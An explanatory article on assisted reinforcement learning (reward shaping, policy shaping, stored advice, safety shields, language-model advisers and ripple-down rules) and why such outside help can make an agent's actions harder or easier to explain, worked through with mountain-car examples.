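# Explaining the actions of reinforcement learning agents that also follow rules, expert advice and policy shaping

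## How outside help enters an agent's choice of action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and then receiving a reward, a number that scores the result. Nobody shows the agent the right answer. Over many attempts, its behaviour shifts towards whatever has earned the most reward. Applications include robots, games, stock control and cloud computing.

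Trial and error is slow in a large environment, so many agents also get outside help, such as a person's approval or disapproval of each move, a few hand-written rules, a solution from an earlier task, or a safety filter. In *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) grouped these methods as assisted reinforcement learning. They also argued that the help can make it harder to understand why an agent acted as it did. How to address this problem depends on where the help enters the agent's choice of action.

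### A car with three actions

The mountain car, a standard test problem, illustrates the basic terms. A car sits in a valley between two steep hills and has to reach the top of the right-hand one. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the left-hand hill to gain momentum. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version in which the agent observes the car's position and velocity, two numbers that together make up the state. At each step the agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing, and these are its three actions. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top, so the agent can lose less only by getting there sooner. One attempt, or episode, ends at the top of the hill or after 1,000 steps.

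A policy is the rule, usually learned, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Many agents build their policy on Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted future reward that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. These experiments use γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its undiscounted value. Bignold and colleagues divide position and velocity into 20 bins each, which makes 400 states. With three actions per state, the agent stores everything it learns about the task in a table of 1,200 Q-values, which all start at zero.

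The agent corrects one entry of the table after each step. The best-known correction rule is Q-learning, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The reward received is r, s′ is the state the agent has reached, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the table's current value. On the car's first step, with α = 0.25, the reward is −1 and every other entry is still zero, so the Q-value of the chosen action drops to −0.25. The two untried actions in that state still have Q-values of zero, so the agent will tend to choose them on its next visit. After many such updates, the table reflects how far each state is from the hilltop.

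An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value could settle early on a mediocre action and never discover a better one. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, it takes the highest-valued action about 93% of the time, since the random draw can also pick it, and each of the others about 3%. A smoother alternative, softmax or Boltzmann choice, makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(Q/τ). A high temperature τ makes the probabilities almost equal, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-valued action.

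### The parts of an assisted agent

All the information discussed so far came from the agent's own interaction with its environment. Bignold and colleagues call information external when it comes from anywhere else. In their example, a person who eats some berries and falls ill learns from experience that the berries are poisonous, whereas a friend's warning beforehand would have been external information. Assisted reinforcement learning covers any method in which the agent uses external information before, during or after training. The term "adviser" can refer to any source of this information, whether a person, a rule set, another agent or a language model.

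Advice passes through the framework's four components in order. If a person watching the mountain car calls out "go left", that person is the first component, the information source. The second, advice interpretation, converts the call into a form the agent can use, in this case the current state paired with the action "accelerate left". The third, the external model, either passes the advice on without storing it or keeps it for later. An external model that keeps advice and returns it when a matching state comes up is called an advice model. The fourth component is the assisted agent, which should behave exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learning agent when it receives no advice.

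Interpreting an adviser's feedback involves choices, such as whether to treat silence as approval or criticism. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, had 26 volunteers judge the moves of a Pac-Man player and found that the volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time. The researchers then told half of them that the agent would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better.

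The timing of assistance also varies. Planned assistance is given at a fixed point, most often before training. Bignold and colleagues describe a robot-soccer experiment in which a person gave the defending team two rules in advance, to move towards the ball when far from it and to do something with the ball when near. Interactive assistance can come at any time from an adviser who watches the agent and reacts.

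Outside help can change what the agent receives (the reward or the state), its internal settings, or its choice of action. An adviser who notices the car repeating itself might change the internal settings by raising ε for a while so that the car explores more, or by adjusting the learning rate α. Bignold and colleagues remark that such changes are simple to make, though it can be difficult to know which setting to adjust and by how much. Most of the literature concerns changes to what the agent receives or to its choice of action.

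### Help through the reward

Reward shaping adds a reward from a designer or adviser to the task's own reward. An early example is Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 bicycle simulation. Without shaping, the agent would have earned a reward only on reaching its goal, which an untrained agent rarely does. Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for cycling towards the goal, and the agent learned faster. The agent applies the same Q-learning correction as before, but with a larger or smaller r, so the help affects its actions only through the resulting Q-values.

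When the extra reward comes from a person saying "right" or "wrong", somebody has to decide what number those words are worth. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, used this form for comparison in 2013:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + B(s, a) × H(s, a)

H stores the feedback as a fixed positive or negative amount. B is a weight that goes up when feedback on that state and action arrives and shrinks at all other steps. Because a single "right" doesn't specify an amount, the researchers tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept whichever worked best. That was 100 in a small Pac-Man game and 1 in a small version of Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road.

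Extra reward can also pull the agent away from the task. If a designer gives the mountain car +2 for every step to the right, a car that shuttles back and forth on the valley floor collects the bonus on every second step and has no incentive to leave. Griffith and colleagues found similar loops. In Frogger, any extra reward above 1 could trap the agent, and in Pac-Man the player oscillated between two neighbouring cells until the ghost came near.

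The known solution, which Bignold and colleagues credit to Andrew Ng and co-workers, is to make the extra reward potential-based. The designer assigns every state a number, its potential Φ(s), and the extra reward for a step is the difference γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, moving to a state with higher potential earns exactly what moving back loses, so the extra reward over any round trip adds up to zero and the agent gains nothing from the loop. Discounting changes the sum slightly, but the best policy for the original task remains the best. Human feedback given move by move rarely has this form. It does little lasting damage if the person eventually stops giving it, because the extra reward then stops too.

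### Help through the choice of action

Policy shaping uses advice to change the choice of action directly rather than through the reward. In its strictest version, the agent takes whatever action the adviser recommends. Advise, the method Griffith and colleagues proposed, instead treats "right" and "wrong" as possibly mistaken labels on the action itself and uses them to estimate the probability that the action is good.

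The mistakes enter through a single number, the consistency C, which is the assumed probability that any given label is correct. Suppose an action in some state has collected n positive and m negative labels. If the action is good, the probability of that record is proportional to C^n (1 − C)^m. If it is bad, the two exponents change places. With no prior reason to lean either way, Bayes' rule divides the first quantity by the sum of both. Everything then cancels except the balance Δ = n − m, which leaves

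Pr_c(a) = C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

At C = 0.5 the adviser is no better than chance, and Pr_c is one half for every action, whatever the labels. As C approaches 1, one more "wrong" label than "right" is nearly enough to rule an action out. Below 0.5, the adviser is wrong more often than right, so the formula reverses the meaning of each label. The derivation assumes that each label is an independent judgement. Cederborg and colleagues point out that this is only approximately true of people, since someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it the same way again.

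The agent now has two opinions about each action. One, Pr_q(a), comes from its own Q-values, for instance by Boltzmann choice. The other is Pr_c(a). Policy shaping multiplies them and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

Pr(a) = Pr_q(a) Pr_c(a) / Σ Pr_q(a′) Pr_c(a′)

Multiplying the probabilities from two sources is the correct way to combine them when the sources are independent given the true answer. Suppose that at the foot of the valley the car's Q-values give "left" a probability of 0.2, "nothing" 0.3 and "right" 0.5. An adviser has given "left" two more positive than negative labels, "right" two more negative than positive, and has never labelled "nothing". With C = 0.7, the value Cederborg and colleagues chose for their human teachers, Pr_c is 0.845 for "left", 0.5 for "nothing" and 0.155 for "right". After multiplying and rescaling, the probabilities are 0.426, 0.378 and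 0.196, so "right" goes from the most likely action to the least likely.

Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the adviser has only one best action in mind for each state, so praise for one action counts against all the others. They replaced Pr_c(a) with C raised to the balance of a, times (1 − C) raised to the summed balances of the other actions. On the same labels, this version gives "left" a probability of about 0.74. The influence of the advice therefore depends on what the designer assumes about the adviser, including the value of C, as well as on what the adviser did. When the researchers gave a simulated adviser a true consistency of 0.8 but set the agent's C to 0.55, the agent learned hardly faster than one with no adviser.

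The critic can also be a neural network. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, kept the multiplication but replaced Pr_c with a network trained beforehand on descriptions of Frogger moves paired with the moves themselves. Because such a network cannot revise its advice during play, they reduced its influence as the agent's training went on.

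Policy shaping combines two policies at every step, whereas probabilistic policy reuse lets just one choose each action. Fernández and Veloso introduced policy reuse in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006) as a way to carry over a solution from an earlier task. At each step, the agent follows the old policy with probability ψ and otherwise makes an epsilon-greedy choice from the Q-values it is currently learning. In their robot-navigation experiments, ψ started each episode at 1 and shrank by 5% with every step, so after 14 steps the agent was following the old policy about half the time. The Q-learning update is the same whichever policy chose the action, so the agent learns its own Q-values even while following the old policy.

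Bignold and colleagues applied the idea to stored advice in the mountain car. The agent always follows a new recommendation on the step when the adviser gives it, and stores it in the advice model. When the car returns to that state, the agent follows the stored recommendation with a probability that starts at 80% and falls by 5% with each episode. Otherwise, or if the model has no advice for the state, it chooses epsilon-greedily. Suppose the stored advice is "left" but the Q-values favour "right". In the first episode the car goes left about 81% of the time and right about 19%, with a small remainder from random draws. Many episodes later it mostly goes right, unless the Q-values have come to favour "left" too.

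The probability of following stored advice falls because advisers make mistakes, and an agent that followed a stored mistake forever could never learn the best policy. The researchers took the accuracy of their "realistic" simulated adviser from an earlier trial, in which people's action recommendations for this task were correct about 95% of the time and their judgements of past actions only about 48%. The agent would have to know the solution already to discard only the wrong advice, so the method makes it less likely to follow any advice over time. Advice can also be given as rules that each cover many states, and the agent follows the matching rule's recommendation with the same declining probability.

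### Shields

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety requirement. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), engineers compute the shield before learning begins, using a safety specification and a rough model of what the environment might do. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". An algorithm uses the specification and the model to find the states in which safety is still achievable no matter how the environment behaves. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system within those states.

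The shield therefore has to look ahead. If a car is heading for a cliff, the shield has to step in at the last point where braking can still stop the car before the edge. The researchers' example is a 100-litre water tank. While the valve is open, up to two litres flow in each second and possibly none flow out, and the valve must hold each setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow could fill the tank.

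A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield acts before, removing the unsafe actions and letting the agent choose freely from the rest. A post-posed shield acts after, replacing the agent's choice with a safe action if the choice is unsafe. This is an override, meaning that an outside component replaces the action the learned policy would have taken. A preemptive shield doesn't override actions, since it only limits which ones the agent can choose. Alshiekh and colleagues require both kinds to interfere as little as possible, and they prove that their construction forbids an action only when, according to the rough model, it might lead to a violation.

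When a shield overrides an agent's action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from it. The designer can penalize the unsafe action the agent proposed, which teaches the agent to avoid it but does not guarantee that it will. Alternatively, the designer can credit the unsafe action with the reward that the substitute earned. The agent then has no incentive to stop proposing the unsafe action, because the shield always replaces it with a safe one. Under either option, the shield has to stay in place after training.

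A human supervisor can also block catastrophic actions during training, as in a method described in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019). A classifier then learns from the blocked cases to do the blocking itself. Unlike a computed shield, this classifier is not backed by a proof.

### What an explanation has to supply

If the car accelerates left at the foot of the valley, an onlooker sees the same movement whatever caused it. "Left" may have had the highest Q-value, or the epsilon-greedy rule may have picked it at random. A stored recommendation may have matched the state, or repeated "wrong" labels on "right" may have shifted the product toward "left". If the car has a shield, the shield may have ruled out "right".

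Bignold and colleagues use "explainability" to mean translating the agent's information into a form that people can understand. They want it to keep people informed of the agent's motivations and to help them track accountability, but they define neither "motivations" nor "accountability". The simplest of three separate requests for explanation is to know whether an action came from the learned policy, a chance draw, an adviser's input, a shield, or several of these together.

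Another way to understand an action is to know what the agent was aiming at. A reinforcement learning agent's aims, in a limited sense, are the future reward that its Q-values predict for an action and the events that would produce that reward. For example, we might say, "It backed up because it expected to reach the hilltop sooner that way." A randomly drawn action has no such aim, and a substituted action serves the purpose of whoever wrote the safety specification.

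Accountability means being able to establish which people must answer for an action and on what grounds. The candidates include the designer who set the reward, the adviser, the author of the safety specification and the operator who deployed the agent. Knowing which component determined the action reduces the number of candidates but is not enough to establish who is accountable. For example, the interpretation step may have attached an adviser's sound advice to the wrong state, or the designer may have trusted an adviser more than the adviser's record justified.

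An answer to any of these requests is faithful if it names what produced the action, and plausible if a listener would accept it, whether or not it is true. For example, "The car backed up to gain momentum" is plausible in every case above because the physics is right. It is faithful if the car went left because its Q-values, learned from earlier runs, favoured backing up. If the action was drawn at random, the explanation is false, but the listener can't tell that from the sentence alone.

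More faithful explanations are harder to read. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a balance between fidelity, meaning how accurately an output reflects the model's behaviour, and comprehensibility, which requires abstraction or filtering that limits fidelity. For the mountain car, a printout of all 1,200 Q-values, the stored advice and every random draw would leave nothing out, but few passengers would learn much from it.

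## Why outside help can make an action harder to explain

Bignold and colleagues write in their 2021 review that non-experts already struggle at times to see why an agent behaves as it does. They argue that understanding why the agent chose an action becomes "even more difficult" once a designer adds rules, expert assistance, external models or policy shaping. They give this argument one paragraph, report no experiment that compares explanations of assisted and unassisted agents, and do not describe what causes the extra difficulty.

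An agent that learns alone gets its preferences from the task reward it has experienced, so anyone who asks why it prefers one action to another knows where to look, even if the search is hard. Outside help adds more places to look. Some kinds of help also change what the agent stores, so an investigator who looks in the right place may still not find the answer.

### A choice that neither source preferred

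When policy shaping multiplies the agent's probabilities by the adviser's, the product can be highest for an action that neither ranked first. In a mountain-car example, the Q-values rank "left" first, the adviser ranks "right" first, and both rank "nothing" second, so the combined policy can favour "nothing".

| Action | From the Q-values | From the adviser | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
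| Left | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The car will most likely do nothing, although the Q-values favoured "left" and the adviser didn't favour "nothing" either. The action therefore can't be explained by saying that the car expected the most reward from it or that the adviser favoured it. Removing either source lowers the probability of "nothing" from 62% to 40% and makes a different action most likely. Doing nothing is also a poor compromise, because the best policy for this task is always to accelerate, in the direction of travel if the car is moving and in either direction if it is at a standstill.

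The car coasts because "nothing" was a close second in both sources, and each source's top action had a very low probability in the other. This explanation is faithful, but giving it requires both sets of probabilities, and an onlooker who sees the car coasting has neither. Blending makes the explanation longer and more dependent on records, but still possible.

Some methods avoid the problem by letting a single source decide each step, which makes the action easier to explain. Griffith and colleagues tested one called Control Sharing, in which the agent either follows the stored feedback or ignores it. The probability of following it rises when feedback arrives and decays afterwards. In their eight tests, Control Sharing was less useful than multiplying the probabilities. It did worse than the unassisted agent in three tests, while multiplying the probabilities kept the agent close to or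 above the unassisted level in all eight.

### A bonus inside the Q-value

Reward shaping mixes the adviser's influence into the Q-values, leaving no separate column of probabilities to inspect. For example, suppose an agent learns Q-values of 5 and 6 for two actions in a state from the task reward alone, so it prefers the second action. The agent visits this state at most once per episode, and an adviser adds a bonus of 2 whenever it takes the first action there. After enough updates, the table contains 7 and 6, and the agent prefers the first action.

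The explanation "It expected more reward that way" is now true only if "reward" includes the adviser's bonus. The choice earns the agent one point less from the task itself. The table stores only the total, 7, and doesn't record that 5 came from the task and 2 from the adviser.

An engineer who knows about the bonus could subtract it in this state. Subtracting it elsewhere is harder, because Q-learning passes values back to earlier states. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads into this state used to get 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 from what came next, and now gets 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The increase is 0.9 rather than the 1.8 that discounting the bonus by one step would suggest, because the bonus also displaced a better action. To undo the change throughout the table, the engineer would have to know what the agent would have preferred in every later state without the bonus, which amounts to solving the task again.

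The adviser's share of the reward can be large. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) ran a trial in which some people judged the mountain car's moves. Each step in this task gives a reward of −1, which approval raised to 0 and disapproval lowered to −2. On steps where people responded, the agent therefore learned as much from their opinion as from the task. These participants approved in about two thirds of their responses on average.

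### Advice that has gone by the time the agent acts

In many methods, the agent relies less on advice over time. The mountain-car agent that stores recommendations, for example, eventually relies on its Q-values alone, but those Q-values still depend on where it went while it followed the recommendations. In the trial, agents that received recommended actions reached higher speeds and visited more states than agents that received judgements, so the two groups learned from different experience.

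In theory, Q-learning converges to the same values whichever policy gathers the experience, provided that the learning rates are suitable and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Real training usually stops long before the values converge, particularly in large environments, which are the main reason for using advice.

Several recent agents take advice from language models early in training, then stop using it. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to suggest actions for simulated robots and a real robot arm. Their agent's policy is a neural network that outputs action probabilities. At chosen moments, the system sends GPT-5 a batch of recent situations, stores the suggested actions, and adds a training term that makes the network more likely to produce them. The term applies only where a suggestion differs from what the agent already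 favours. In most tasks, it is permanently removed after 30,000 steps, out of a maximum of 500,000. In one comparison, the system queried GPT-5 three times in total, covering 1,500 situations.

Wu and colleagues remove the term so that the agent can settle on a locally optimal policy, meaning one that small changes cannot improve. A task may have several such policies. Early advice can determine which one the agent reaches, but the finished network contains no record of that influence.

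The method in *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) stores advice from a language model, in the form of subgoals and partial solutions, alongside the agent's own successful attempts. Training favours actions that resemble the stored ones, but this influence becomes negligible once the agent's own estimates are reliable. The method also deletes entries that the agent rarely uses, so an investigator might not find the advice behind an early habit.

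The adviser to one cyber-defence agent never chooses an action, even during training. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained this agent to protect a simulated company network of 13 machines from an intruder who spreads from one machine to the next. The agent can, for instance, analyse a machine, remove the intruder from it or restore it. After a warm-up period, in every tenth round of training, the system shows a language model up to 20 situations in which the intruder had just spread and prompts it for advice on the affected machines. If the agent's own choice in such a situation matches the current advice, its training reward for that step goes up by at most 0.01. The designers discard the language model before they deploy the agent.

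A complete log of the deployed agent's actions would therefore contain no advice and no overrides, but the advice given during training still improved its performance. Against an intruder that sweeps through the network before heading for its most important part, the agent finished with an average score of −9.7 in the first of two test environments, compared with −27.7 for the same training without advice (scores closer to zero are better). This comparison measures the effect of the whole advice scheme on average performance. Neither it nor the log can establish whether the agent restored a particular machine on a particular day because of the advice. Methods for tracing learned influence try to answer that question.

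The word "advice" is ambiguous here because some of it comes from the program rather than the language model. Before the language model has answered anything, the program gives small default bonuses for restoring machines and removing intruders. When the latest answer leaves out a newly affected machine, the program fills in "restore" at full weight. An agent that readily restores machines may have learned this from the language model, from a fallback that the designers wrote, or from the penalties of the task. Each source traces back to different people, but the trained network looks the same from outside in each case.

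### Advice that is wrong, late or contradictory

Naming the adviser's contribution doesn't fully explain an action if the agent received different input from what the adviser intended. The mountain-car trial by Bignold and colleagues gives some idea of how often this happens. They recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning and explained the best strategy to all of them beforehand. Ten could recommend "left" or "right" for the next step, and ten could approve or disapprove of the last one. At first, the students had half a second per step to press a key.

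| | Correct, as a share of advice given | Share of steps with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended actions | 94.9% | 47.3% |
| Judgements of past actions | 48.5% | 26.9% |

Bignold and colleagues reused these figures in their later experiments with simulated advisers. The gap in accuracy is far too large to be chance, even with 20 people. The gap in how often people gave advice is less certain. Its p-value is about 0.11, so by the usual threshold of 0.05 it could be chance. The researchers called it significant because they had set their threshold at 0.1146, which is also the p-value of one of their own questionnaire results.

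The researchers suspect that late key presses caused the poor judgements. Ignorance is an unlikely cause, since everyone had heard the solution. A recommendation that arrives one step late is usually still right, because neighbouring states in the mountain car mostly share the same best action. But a late judgement applies to the agent's next action, and an untrained agent often changes its action from one step to the next. The locations of the errors fit this explanation. Wrong recommendations clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while wrong judgements had no obvious pattern.

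If the researchers are right, even a perfectly kept log could be misleading. It might contain the entry "disapproved of accelerating right" when the person actually disapproved of the previous move. An explanation based on that entry would match the feedback the agent received but misrepresent what the person meant.

An agent that stores feedback can repeat such an error. One of the agents in the later experiments keeps each judgement and may apply it again when it repeats the same action in the same state, with the same falling probability as for stored recommendations. A single mistaken key press can then produce a series of rewards or penalties, even after the person who pressed it has left. The effect of unreliable advice also depends on the method. At a consistency of 0.485, the formula in Advise turns one "right" label into a probability of 0.485 that the action is right, so the label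 has almost no effect. Reward shaping with a fixed bonus makes no such correction and adds the full bonus.

In their review, Bignold and colleagues mention other ways advice can go wrong, such as rules that cover states where they should not apply, advice that is no longer correct, and trainers who try to sabotage the agent.

Disagreement between advisers adds to the problem. If one adviser labels an action "right" three times and another labels it "wrong" three times, Advise stores only the difference between the counts, which is zero. It then assigns the action a probability of one half, as it would if nobody had labelled it. Someone who later reads the stored value would wrongly conclude that the agent had received no advice about the action.

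As an alternative, the review describes keeping a separate model for each adviser, with data on how reliable that adviser has been. This preserves the disagreement, but the agent still has to resolve it, and the explanation has to include how it did so. The review leaves open how an agent should choose between advisers or measure its trust in them. Crowdsourcing makes these questions harder because the advisers may be anonymous and number in the thousands.

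### When the help can be subtracted again

Potential-based shaping, which adds an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, is a partial exception to this argument. Anyone who knows the extra reward can remove its effect from the learned values exactly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

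The proof is short. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards, discounted back to the start, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that the second bracket contributes, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The extra reward therefore adds up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does along the way. Writing Q for the true values of the best policy in the original task and Q′ for those with shaping gives

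Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term is the same for every action in a given state. In the state with values 5 and 6, a potential of 2 produces 3 and 4. The second action is still ahead by one point, and adding 2 to each number restores the original values. The bonus in the earlier example could reverse the choice because it went to only one action.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't affect the usual ways of choosing an action. Epsilon-greedy choice depends only on which action has the highest value, and in Boltzmann choice the factor e^(−Φ(s)/τ) appears in every term and cancels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this to the advantage, which is an action's Q-value minus the state's value under the agent's policy. Both values shift by Φ(s), so their difference stays the same. An explanation that compares actions,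 such as "backing up is worth one point more", is therefore true with or without the shaping, but one that quotes a single value is wrong about the task until someone adds the potential back.

All this applies to the values at the end of learning. For an agent still in training, Wiewiora proved a related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011). He compared a shaped agent with an unshaped one whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts and they choose their next action with the same probabilities. Adding Φ(s) to the Q-values of a half-trained shaped agent therefore gives the values of an agent that started from the designer's guesses, not one that started without them. The guesses lose influence only as experience replaces them.

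The reply has limits, most of which Bahrpeyma (2026) describes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The main one is that move-by-move human feedback rarely has the required form, since nothing ensures that rewards for single actions cancel over a longer path. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless it only rescales the original reward.

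A designer can let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, but the learned values then shift by different amounts for different actions. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the agent then has to add the potential back each time it chooses. For example, if two actions have task values of 5 and 6 and potentials of 0 and 2, the agent's value table would contain 5 and 4. Anyone reading the table without the correction would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers the first action, even though the second has both the higher task value and the higher potential.

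If an episode stops after three steps in a state with a potential of 10, shaping leaves an extra term of about 7.3 in the return at γ = 0.9. An agent that can choose between endings may also prefer one for that reason alone. The standard remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

Potentials that change during training cause a different difficulty. Shaping can still leave the best policy unchanged, provided that each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next. But as Müller and Kudenko point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the shaping is no longer equivalent to a different set of starting values. A table entry that the agent last updated long ago reflects an older potential, so subtracting the current potential doesn't fully remove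 the effect of shaping.

The reply is weaker still for agents that use neural networks. Wiewiora's result is about tables, in which each correction changes one entry, whereas correcting a network's output for one state also changes its output for others. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential does not change the best policy, but Müller and Kudenko found that it measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning, which uses such networks.

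Designers may also have practical reasons to prefer rewards that they cannot subtract. Martinez and colleagues compared potential-based shaping with their own bonuses, which they do not claim preserve the best policy. The agent trained with their bonuses did better in all four combinations of environment and intruder. In three of the four, the best potential-based agent did worse than the agent with no shaping. This is weak evidence against potential-based shaping in general, because the two kinds of help differed in content as well as form. The potential came from a hand-built threat score, and the bonuses came from a language model. Still, a designer who looked only at these scores would choose the bonuses, which are harder to remove afterwards.

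### Whether an unassisted agent is any clearer

The 2021 claim is a comparison, so it also depends on how well anyone can explain an agent that had no help. Bignold and colleagues accept that unaided agents can already be hard to understand. A policy network that learns only from the task reward may have millions of weights, and no single weight means much to a reader. Training with an adviser need not add more weights, so explaining how the network turns an observation into an action is much the same problem in both cases.

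This objection is right about the network's internal workings, but it is weaker when the question is where a preference came from. For the unassisted network, a rough answer is the task reward in the situations the agent happened to meet, together with chance and the designer's settings. For the cyber-defence agent, the same answer might leave out the language model whose advice produced the behaviour. If a shield also checks the network's actions before they take effect, an explanation has to cover the shield's rule as well.

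Outside help can also make some actions easier to explain. When a person tells the mountain car to go left, the agent that accepts recommendations always goes left on that step, so "The person told it to" is a short, faithful explanation that is easy to understand. Actions become harder to explain when the agent blends the recommendation with its own values, or learns from it and continues acting after the person has gone.

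## Giving help as rules that people can read

In the examples so far, people lose track of advice because the agent converts it into, for example, a bonus inside a Q-value or the weights of a network. An agent can also keep advice in its original form. For example, if a car stores "if there is an obstacle on the right, turn left" as a rule, its designer can check whether the last action came from that rule. The car is then easier to understand than one that learned to steer without help. Several research groups have built such agents. Their results support this benefit for decisions based on the rules, but those decisions are often only part of what the agent does.

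### Adding a rule as an exception

Bignold and colleagues store rules in a decision tree that grows one correction at a time, a technique called ripple-down rules. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, Brameld, Castro and colleagues (2024) used the technique to train simulated rescue teams and traced it to software that pathologists could teach to interpret blood tests. The technique suits advisers who don't program, because they only have to explain one disagreement at a time and never need to understand the whole tree.

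The agent shows the adviser the current state and the action it has selected. If the adviser disagrees, the system also shows the cornerstone case, which is the stored state in which the adviser first recommended that action. The adviser names a better action and picks a difference between the two states as the condition for taking it. The system adds this as a new rule and stores the current state as the rule's cornerstone case.

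The simulated car in these experiments has eight collision sensors, each of which detects an obstacle or doesn't, and a speed of 1 to 5 metres per second. It can speed up, slow down, turn slightly left or right, or do nothing. The tree starts with a default that leaves every choice to the agent. Suppose the car first meets an obstacle on its right and the adviser recommends turning left, which becomes rule 1. The car then meets an obstacle on its left. Rule 1 doesn't match, so the adviser adds a second rule, to turn right, which applies only in states where rule 1 doesn't match. These two rules are, in slightly simplified form, the whole driving tree that Bignold and colleagues tested.

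A third correction shows how exceptions work. The car enters a narrow corridor with obstacles on both sides. Rule 1 matches, so the car would turn left, towards the other wall. The system displays rule 1's cornerstone case. Unlike in that case, the car now has an obstacle on its left as well and is going faster. The adviser picks the obstacle on the left as the relevant difference and recommends slowing down. Because rule 1 matched, the system places the new rule beneath it as an exception.

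| Rule | When it applies | Action | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No other rule applies | The agent's own choice | None |
| 1 | Obstacle on the right | Turn left | Obstacle on the right, 2 m/s |
| 2 | Rule 1 doesn't match, and there is an obstacle on the left | Turn right | Obstacle on the left, 2 m/s |
| 3 | Exception to rule 1: obstacle on the left as well | Slow down | Obstacles on both sides, 3 m/s |

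If rule 3 later slows the car, the explanation is that there were obstacles on both sides and that the adviser added this rule after rejecting a left turn in a similar corridor. The exception only affects states that used to end at rule 1, so it doesn't change the rest of the tree.

How well a rule works depends on which difference the adviser picks. In one example from Brameld and colleagues, the software set no goal for an injured fire-brigade member who was buried under rubble. The trainer corrected this to "unbury" and chose "buried" as the reason, so the rule also covered buried civilians. If the trainer had chosen "is a member of a rescue team", the rule would have been just as easy to read, but the system would have tried to dig out every rescuer, buried or not, and no civilians. The trainer could also rewind the simulation to the moment of a mistake, so that the system stored the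 right state. The students who pressed their keys late in the mountain-car trial could not do this.

### Two interactions instead of 232

Bignold and colleagues compared rules with advice given for one state at a time. They used simulated advisers and gave both kinds the same knowledge. In the self-driving task, the state-by-state adviser intervened 232 times on average and the rule-giving adviser twice. In the mountain car task, an adviser who knew the full solution needed 254 interventions without rules and two with them. The rules were to go right if the car was moving right, and left otherwise. Advisers who knew only part of the solution needed between 45 and 227 interventions without rules, and three with them.

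The agents performed about equally well with either form of advice. In the self-driving task, agents with either form did better than an agent with no adviser. In the mountain car task, agents whose adviser knew only the bottom of the valley ended up doing worse than the unassisted agent, probably because they followed the advice for too long.

The experiment's design more or less guaranteed the low counts, because each simulated adviser started with a finished tree and gave one rule per intervention. The number of interventions therefore equals the number of rules in the tree. People would have to think of the rules themselves and would sometimes pick the wrong difference. Bignold and colleagues didn't measure the time or mental effort this takes, and they expect rules to need more of both. The experiments are good evidence that rules can convey a lot of advice in few messages. They provide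 no direct evidence about explanation, because nobody was asked to explain the car's behaviour using the tree.

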